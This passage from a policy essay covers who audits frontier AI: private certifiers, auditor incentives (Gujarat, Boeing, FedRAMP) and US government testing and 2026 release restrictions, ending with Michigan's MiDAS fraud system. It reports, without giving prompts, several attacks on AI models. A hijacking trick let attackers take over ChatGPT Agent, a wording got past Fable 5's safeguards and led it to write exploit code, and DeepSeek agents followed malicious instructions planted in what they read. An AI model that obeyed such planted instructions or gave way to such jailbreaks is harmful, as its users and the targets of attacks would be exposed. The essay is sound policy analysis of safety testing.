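A company may refuse an audit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes an incentive to accept one. If a government-authorised certifier found that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for harm) over customers' misuse. The protection would not extend to other kinds of law, such as civil rights or consumer protection.

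Certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knows which approach is best, so a country should try several at once. Certifiers would assess the whole company, because developers now adjust their models almost weekly. They could also pass safety lessons between rivals that might break antitrust law by talking directly.

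Competition is also the scheme's main weakness. If a strict certifier and a lax one can grant the same shield, a developer that wants it at the lowest cost will go to the lax one, and the strict one will lose business until it relaxes its standards. Leicht's comparison with credit-rating agencies concerns the same danger. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom and would keep the certifiers under government oversight. But officials must recognise a lax certifier before they can punish it, which takes some of the expertise that the scheme is supposed to draw from the private sector.

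The shield would also move losses onto victims. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could not recover its costs from the developer, and might not recover them from the criminal, who could be abroad or have no money. Brundage and colleagues, who include Ball, warn that a broad shield in return for shallow audits would make things worse for almost everyone. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions would not have prevented. A legislature could limit the shield to such cases, though developers would then have less reason to join.

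Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that does not fear lawsuits can stay out of it. Ball accepts this and wants the scheme to compete with existing law. The scheme may suit a company with many business customers, who will ask about certificates, but it offers little protection against a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use and so has no customers for it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

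The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who needed a certificate from the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants and placed about half of them, at random, in a reformed scheme:

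- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, well above the usual rate.
- Independent engineers went back to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

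Auditors in the reformed scheme were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both schemes at the same time reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so dishonest people entering the trade cannot fully explain the old system's failure. The certificates had not prevented that failure. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show which one mattered most.

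The same four economists later tested whether more government inspections would help by doubling the inspection rate for some plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance improved only slightly, probably because inspectors were better at finding extreme polluters when they chose their own targets. Random rechecks keep auditors honest, but a supervisor of AI audits that knows the industry should also be free to recheck audits it finds suspicious.

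### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' own employees to do some of the state's checking when it certifies aircraft. The FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported to the agency. Under a system that Boeing had joined by 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to its managers. Around the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, an FAA office of about 45 people supervised roughly 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work.

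The aircraft had new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Investigators for the US House transportation committee found that four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, and that none of them told the agency. Boeing later made the software more powerful, and FAA engineers did not fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

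Pressure from Boeing was part of the problem. In a survey the company ran in 2016, 39 per cent of the employees acting for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Brundage and colleagues conclude from this case that self-certification creates dangerous conflicts of interest and that auditors must do rigorous technical work of their own.

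Flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' staff, so delegation alone does not explain the crashes. The FAA had also let its own understanding of a critical system fall behind. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA power to approve the people Boeing picks and made it illegal to interfere with their work. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and it returned part of that job to Boeing only in 2025. No American agency could take back the work of an auditor that a developer hires under the accord, because the audit was never the state's job.

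### Who checks the government's cloud software?

The US government already uses auditors paid by the companies they assess to check computer security. When a company wants to sell cloud services (software and storage that run in its own data centres) to federal agencies, it hires an approved firm to assess those services. A small office called FedRAMP then reviews the assessment. ProPublica investigated how this worked for GCC High, a Microsoft product that holds highly sensitive data for the Justice Department and others.

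A former FedRAMP reviewer said that in 2020 the two firms Microsoft had hired admitted privately that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence when they were unwilling to raise them with the client or put them in an official report. The government might never have learned of these doubts otherwise, but the arrangement also meant that the official reports could not be trusted to contain the assessors' real opinions.

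One of the firms, Kratos, recommended the product. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had also enlisted Kratos to guide it through the initial approval and carry out the annual assessments that followed. FedRAMP thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder and put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to a loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision and says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, and the agency that houses FedRAMP says the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors.

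FedRAMP's own reviewers spent 480 hours on the product and could not establish how Microsoft encrypted data moving between servers. Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should accept the assessor's conclusion because FedRAMP had approved the assessor. If an agency rejects its own auditors' answers, he told ProPublica, "that's not a 'me' problem". Microsoft was therefore able to use a private assessment, meant to help the government check the company, as an argument against further checks.

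A new review team concluded in 2024 that it lacked confidence in the product's overall security. FedRAMP authorised it anyway that December, with conditions, largely because agencies were already using it. The reviewers were skilled enough to see the problem, but the government would have struggled to give up the product. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) treats the case as a warning for agencies now adopting AI.

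### What the AI arrangements lack

| | Gujarat after the reform | Boeing 737 MAX | Cloud assessors | AI auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the checker | Researchers, at random | Boeing | The cloud company | The developer |
| Who paid | A central pool | Boeing | The cloud company | No rule; donors fund some evaluators |
| Who rechecked the work | Independent engineers, for a fifth of readings | The FAA, but not closely enough | FedRAMP, for years | Nobody has to |
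| How able the supervisor was | Able to find the worst polluters | Too few people who understood the new software | Skilled, but short of staff and leverage | No supervisor |

The accord meets none of these conditions reliably. It is most likely to meet the one on pay, because some evaluators need no money from developers. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But a developer can instead hire a firm that depends on it for income, and even an evaluator with its own money needs the developer's permission for access. The verification bodies in some of the federal bills would at least have a public supervisor, though Gujarat's certified auditors also had one.

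Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and avoid depending on any one client. Rules in other fields often treat dependence as a concern once a single client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. AI auditors will struggle to stay below that because there are only about five frontier developers. A firm that audited all of them and had no other clients would get an average of 20 per cent of its income from each.

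Rechecking audits works best when someone other than the developer chooses the auditor. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year in profit from a developer and expects to lose the client for five years if it reports a serious fault. Reporting the fault would then cost it $1 million. If a second team rechecks one audit in five and catches every false report among them, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $5 million before the auditor is better off telling the truth. Few small evaluators could pay that. If someone else assigns the work, the auditor doesn't lose business by reporting the fault, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

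Careful auditors might welcome such rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by a commercial auditor, argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from cheaper rivals who do not. The writer has an interest in saying so, but evidence from Gujarat supports the point, because plants there had little reason to pay extra for an accurate reading that might get them into trouble.

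Copying the Gujarat reform would be harder with AI. An engineer can measure soot again and compare the result with a legal limit, but AI auditors have to interpret ambiguous evidence, and two honest teams may disagree. The second team would therefore have to check whether the first looked in the right places and reported what it found, as well as compare conclusions. Random assignment also requires auditors whom every developer can safely admit. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Developers should be able to reject an auditor for a security reason that an outsider can examine, but not because the last report was harsh.

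### The case for private auditors

Private auditors can pay higher salaries than a government agency, hire faster, and change their methods without waiting for a new regulation. One that works with several developers can carry a good safety practice from one to another. Brundage and colleagues also think that leaving audits to private bodies keeps any single institution from controlling all AI oversight. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a reason to take this argument seriously.

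FedRAMP's recent history strengthens the argument. The Trump administration cut its staff to about two dozen people and its budget to $10 million, the lowest in a decade. People who had worked there told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp. Officials can also have private interests. Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department official who had pressed FedRAMP to approve Microsoft's product, joined Microsoft in 2025. Microsoft says there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and the approval.

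These are good reasons to let private experts do the checking, but the developer does not have to choose the experts. Brundage and colleagues themselves want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accounting firms after the Enron scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw credentials, and the government would have final approval of its rules. They do not choose a payment model because there is little evidence on the alternatives, but they suggest levies on the industry or payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk.

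A body that chose the auditors would become a political target. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much research on AI risk. An administration that distrusted the movement could exclude the most experienced evaluators with ties to it. Published criteria, a right of appeal, and a board with members from outside both government and the AI industry would make that harder.

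Auditing the six companies in the accord at AAL-2 would cost about $6 million a year at the lowest estimate, and having a second team redo one audit would add $1 million. Together this is less than FedRAMP's reduced budget, and a levy on the companies could cover it. The government would still need its own staff to read the reports and recognise weak ones. The FAA's experience suggests that it would struggle to keep such staff if it left all the technical work to others.

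## Can governments test the models themselves, and who checks the testers?

The United States and Britain already test frontier models themselves, the United States mainly through CAISI, a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Britain through UK AISI. Neither body depends on fees from developers, so neither has the motive that led auditors in Gujarat to misreport pollution. But both can test only what companies agree to show them, and their officials face political pressures. In the summer of 2026, the US government took Anthropic's newest models off the market and held back OpenAI's, and the public could not read the evidence for either decision.

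### How testing before release works

CAISI tests AI models under agreements with their developers. Its forerunner signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had renegotiated both and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements allow tests before and after a model's public release, but they are voluntary, so a company can withdraw.

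When a model is nearly ready, the developer gives the testers access to it, often more than a customer would get. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given UK AISI unpublished details of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. Testers measure what a malicious user could do with a model, for instance with hacking challenges. They also look for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get help that the model's safeguards should block.

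The findings go to the developer, which decides what to do about them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user, in July 2025. Soon afterward, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in it. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but this depended on its willingness to hear about them and act, because neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a developer to fix anything.

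Even skilled testers miss flaws that the public later finds. Suppose one attempt in a thousand gets past a model's safeguards. Testers who make 1,000 independent attempts have a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of finding nothing, while users who make 10,000 will almost certainly find a way through. A government that tests a model before launch should therefore expect somebody to break the safeguards afterwards, and should decide in advance how serious a break must be for the government to act.

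### An evaluation that anyone can repeat

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In simulations, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

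The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, so the evaluation had a political use as well as a technical one. But CAISI described its methods and DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so sceptics in other countries can rerun the tests.

Outsiders can't do the same for an unreleased American model, so they depend on what the testers choose to publish. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models and described how their abilities had grown, mostly without revealing which company had made which model. Readers of such a report can learn that safeguards are generally improving, but not whether to trust a particular product.

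### What the two institutes have to work with

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Annual budget | About $15 million | About £66 million, by its own account |
| Staff | Very few; no permanent leader in November 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Publication | Stopped by November 2026 | Trends and selected results |

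The $15 million figure in Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026) comes from an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. CAISI's money passes through NIST's budget, so the figure is best treated as approximate. It equals about 4 cents a year per US resident, compared with nearly £1 per resident in Britain. Sexton, who works at the think tank Third Way, considers $15 million too little to test models systematically and wants at least $100 million.

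The comparison understates what the US government can do, because the National Security Agency (NSA) also has experts who can assess a model's hacking ability, and its budget is secret. But it still shows the Commerce Department's spending priorities. S&P Global (2026) reports that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, has asked for $301 million for enforcement. That is about twenty times the budget of the office that is supposed to tell the bureau how dangerous a model is.

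CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. Axios reported in May that Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was pushed out as director after four days and replaced by Chris Fall. By November the centre again had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

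### What the US government did in 2026

The federal government had declined to regulate frontier models when the year began. It changed course after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking ability.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Testing agreements covering five companies | The companies' consent | An announcement |
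| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | The president's authority over federal agencies | The full order |
| By 9 June | Reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing | Ordinary supervision within the executive branch | Press reports citing unnamed sources |
| 12 June to 1 July | Withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law, though lawyers dispute this | The government's letter, after Bloomberg obtained it |
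| 26 June to 9 July | Limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | None, since it was a request | OpenAI's own account |
| August | Framework for reviewing models before release | Executive Order 14409 | Nothing |

### Executive Order 14409

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability and a voluntary framework for government access to models. A model above a certain threshold on the tests becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models cross it. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.

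The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. A public launch could come even later. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers might never become a covered model.

President Trump addressed the order to agencies, and it creates no duties for companies. One clause rules out reading it as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". As the law professor J. Benton Heath (2026) explains in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the government would need a statute to require a licence, and the order invokes none. The order also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so if a review ran to 60 days, the developer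 could stop cooperating but could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the testers need more time.

The order also gave civilian testers a smaller role. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency lead the work, and NIST is only one of the bodies they consult. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Officials needed no new power to give such an instruction, because Congress has never written CAISI's duties into law.

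Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as many of its findings as possible. In his letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he argued that published findings help researchers outside government and that the DeepSeek evaluations had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. ABC News' November report indicates that his request failed.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

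Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding access to either version by any foreign national, anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

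The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended, gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a wording that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model pointed out a number of software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

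Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also causes harmless requests from programmers to be refused more often. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models returned the next day. Lutnick confirmed the decision on social media, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

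This account comes mostly from a company with a great deal of money at stake. The government's side comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security and testified to a House committee in July. S&P Global reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked who had made the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

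Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with other evidence. CAISI had worked on Anthropic's safeguards before, and the US government and UK AISI had both attacked them in the weeks before launch. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Sexton writes that Amazon's warning reached officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations. CAISI may have been alarmed at first and changed its mind, or it may have thought the safeguards strong but the model too dangerous anyway. Senior officials may also have acted without waiting for CAISI. An assessment by CAISI would show which of these happened, but the government has not published one.

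### Is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had not previously used one to stop people from using a chatbot.

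*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, finds the legal basis for Commerce's restriction uncertain. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China, but it barred every foreign national and identified no such use. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

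Even if that statute covers the models, the government still has to show that somebody exported them. Export rules cover sending technology abroad and "releasing" it to a foreigner inside the United States. A Fable user receives an answer but never sees the model's weights. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and under a rule it issued in 2016, potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

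The government would likely reply that access can amount to a release, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own on the answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, but the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good, though a judge might defer more to officials on national security. A user of the models sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later.

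### GPT-5.6 and the permission that nobody gave

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

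OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. CAISI ran more tests, OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the company launched the model publicly on 9 July.

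A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" to release GPT-5.6. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If the model had then caused a disaster, officials could have said that OpenAI alone chose to release it, while OpenAI could have said that it waited until the government was satisfied.

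### A framework that companies could hear about but citizens could not read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. The official who confirmed this gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed companies on 4 August, people familiar with the plans told Semafor.

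The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. A small developer not invited to the briefing would have to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing the terms.

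### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now controls frontier releases without any licensing law. It sets the standard a model must meet and influences who gets early access and when the public gets it. In his view, this system emerged through a series of steps. Ten days after promising not to require permission, the government forced one company's models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a restriction it disliked, and Conner thinks it did so because of what had happened to the first company.

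Kessler came close to confirming this. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path in the executive order. Companies that volunteer therefore do so under threat of those limits.

The diagnosis has support across party lines. Dean Ball, who favours private certifiers, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had really set up an involuntary approval regime. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) includes comments from Adam Thierer, a libertarian, who worried about what happens to companies that fall out of political favour.

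No law makes it an offence to launch a frontier model without permission, as the White House says, and two episodes in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system. But a proper licensing system publishes its conditions and gives companies a way to appeal. Anthropic could formally apply for an export licence in June, but the government had published no criteria for restoring access. OpenAI had received only a request, so it had no decision to appeal. Outsiders cannot tell whether developers have needed informal permission since then, because the document that might settle it is secret.

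Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power over model releases, with compulsory disclosure and court review. He accepts that another administration might have restricted the same model for good reasons, but he fears that secrecy would hide abuse. Officials could, for example, let one party's national committee use a powerful new model before an election and refuse the other, or delay a company's model while a rival with ties to the president's family launched its own. He has no evidence that either has happened, but nobody outside the process could rule it out.

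### De Mooy's test

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, starts from the premise that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable. What she wants to know is whether the review follows rules or merely reserves discretion to officials. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes that a developer, a business customer and a member of Congress should all be able to answer these:

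1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
3. Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

Under her standards, a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model. If the government misses a deadline, the developer should be able to release the model by default. A company that gets an unfavorable decision should receive written reasons and be able to appeal to a different authority. The government should publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and how long the reviews took, and should promptly tell the public about any restriction.

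The test is hard to apply to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, because De Mooy designed it for planned reviews and the letter was closer to an emergency order. The withdrawal is also the case where the government used the most power.

| Question | Answer in June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The letter named two models. The NSA's threshold did not yet exist, and weaker models that could do the same tasks stayed on sale. | Fail |
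| How long, and what then? | The government announced no time limit and no steps towards reinstatement. It took 19 days. | Fail |
| Who gets access? | The government approved some American organisations on 26 June but published no criteria. | Fail |
| How can the developer object? | It could negotiate, and did. It had seen only verbal evidence on the first day. | Mostly fail |
| What will the public learn? | Anthropic announced the order and Bloomberg published the letter. Kessler took questions from Congress a month later. | Mostly fail |

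Anthropic could also have sued, but Congress exempted decisions under the export control statute from the law normally used to challenge agencies in court. That leaves narrower claims, such as that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

An emergency excuses some of these failures. An official who believes that criminals are about to use a model to attack hospitals can't wait for an appeal, and can't have published a rule for every new danger. The third question also matters less in the first day or two. But none of this explains why the reasons were still missing after 19 days, or after Anthropic had fixed the problem. A fair emergency power would let officials act at once, but require them to give the company written reasons within a few days and the public a summary soon afterwards. The order would lapse if they did not.

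The five questions in De Mooy's test concern the review of individual models, but many dangers arise from groups of AI agents that work together and use one another's output. She partly acknowledges this gap. The government's testers had examined GPT-5.6 before launch, for example, but two days after its public release, agents running on it took part in the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. A review that answered all five questions perfectly could still have missed this risk if the reviewers had looked only at what customers might do with the product.

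### The case for secrecy and discretion

Officials have good reasons to keep parts of their testing secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass the test without making it safer. The questions may also reveal what American intelligence agencies know about other countries' weapons or computer networks. Publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help people who want to misuse the model.

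Confidentiality also helps the government get access to models. Testing is voluntary, and the executive order promises to protect the intellectual property of companies that take part. If CAISI published every embarrassing result, a developer might stop sending models. Some of the bills in Congress would create a legal duty to submit to testing. That would weaken this argument, because the government would no longer need to offer confidentiality to get companies to cooperate.

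The arguments for discretion are that it is faster and that fixed rules quickly go out of date. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5's launch without waiting for the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A developer can also design a model to fall just below a published threshold.

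These are strong reasons to hide test questions and to let officials act first in an emergency, but weak reasons to hide anything else. De Mooy points out that export rules have long stated which encryption key lengths and computer speeds trigger controls, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The NSA could likewise announce that it reviews any model able to break into a well-defended network without help, and keep the test networks secret. An attacker would also learn nothing useful from a notice that a review took 22 days and ended in approval.

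### Who checks the testers?

Private auditing fails when the developer controls the auditor, and government testing can fail similarly if officials who want a particular answer control the testers. In November, Associated Press sources said that staff at CAISI, which is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been told to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Informal instructions are hard to trace, so if a tester softened a finding after a phone call, a congressional committee might never learn who had called.

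The classified process concentrates power further. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and take no money from developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

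The research centres would be a useful check on technical errors but a weaker one on political pressure, because the defence department sponsors several of them and would choose which to use. An inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could better judge whether officials had treated two companies alike. Both can employ people with security clearances, so they could read the classified tests without publishing them.

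Bovens's definition of accountability applies to governments as well as companies. In July the House committee had an official to question, which no legislature had when developers tested their own models in private. But Kessler could decline to answer questions about Amazon's role and refer members to an office that was no longer publishing, and the committee had no written assessment to question him about. When a government runs the tests, voters have somebody to blame, but they can't judge that person's work without seeing the results.

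Another government could act as a check. UK AISI had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so it was unusually well placed to judge whether Amazon's discovery was serious. But the American order barred all foreign nationals, which on its face included Britain's testers, and Conner lists as an open question whether the secret framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. In December 2024 the British and American institutes published joint results for OpenAI's o1 model, which solved 45 per cent of the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, against 35 per cent for the best earlier model. A similar joint statement in June 2026, even a short one, would have given the public a second opinion on the decision to withdraw Fable 5.

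## Who answers when an AI system bought by a public agency fails?

When an AI system bought by a public agency fails, the agency may be unable to explain what went wrong, and the company that wrote the software may owe nothing to the people the failure harmed.

When an AI system bought by a public agency fails, responsibility for the failure usually disappears in stages. Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of home care a week until 2016, when an assessor entered her answers into a new computer program and it cut her care to 32. Crawford and Schultz recount in *AI Systems as State Actors* that neither the assessor nor the state could help her. The state knew little about how the software had been written or tested. Lawyers had to sue and have the code examined to learn that it misjudged people with conditions like hers.

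Trade secrecy can keep even the agency that bought a system from learning how it works. Houston's school district rated its teachers with software from SAS, which refused to show its methods to the teachers or the district. During a lawsuit, SAS let one expert examine them, but the expert had to work in SAS's office on a SAS laptop and take notes with pen and paper.

The contract can then limit what the company pays. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees, so an agency that pays $1 million a year and faces $20 million in claims might recover a twentieth of its loss. The people harmed did not sign the contract and usually can't enforce it. The official who approved the decision is left to answer for it, but she can truthfully say that she relied on a system her agency had told her to use. The same problem can arise when a police force buys face recognition or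 a coastguard buys software for spotting people in the water.

### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan spent $47 million on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began checking unemployment benefit claims for fraud in October 2013. A federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed chains of rules, called logic trees, and did not learn from data. It is still a good case to study because years of litigation have revealed who did what.

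The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, described how it worked:

- MiDAS compared claimants' records with what employers reported, and sent a questionnaire when they differed.
- Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. MiDAS treated silence as deliberate fraud.
- Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant denied giving false information on purpose. One option was "I needed the money".
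- The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount. If the claimant didn't pay, it took tax refunds and wages.

One rule, called income spreading, averaged a claimant's pay over a quarter, which could create false evidence of hidden income. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight, the rule would make it look as if she had earned $500 every week and hidden it. MiDAS recorded one claimant, Khadija Cole, as having earned exactly $733.45 a week for three months.

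Patti Jo Cahoo received a bill for $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. She had stopped claiming benefits almost two years earlier and no longer read the agency's messages. She discovered the full amount on her credit report.

An early review of about 22,000 fully automated findings concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. In 2017 the agency finished a larger review of about 62,800 findings and rejected 85 per cent of those MiDAS had made alone and 44 per cent of those involving staff. That is about 44,000 false findings in total, and the usual estimate is that the state wrongly accused 40,000 people. Findings involving staff were wrong less often, but their error rate was still high, partly because staff had to apply the same logic trees.

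The accused paid first, and taxpayers later covered the refunds and a settlement. Michigan refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. The total was nearly as much as the system had cost.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and Bovens later took it up. Thompson asked who is morally to blame for a decision that many people helped to make.

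Thompson proposed judging each person separately. He held people responsible if their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance that was not their own fault. Sharing responsibility with others does not reduce it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores the subordinates and advisers who shaped the decision. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that lets everyone in it escape blame.

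A 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* shows how many parties were involved in MiDAS and why each defendant said the fault lay elsewhere.

| Who | Part in MiDAS | Explanation | Result for them |
|---|---|---|---|
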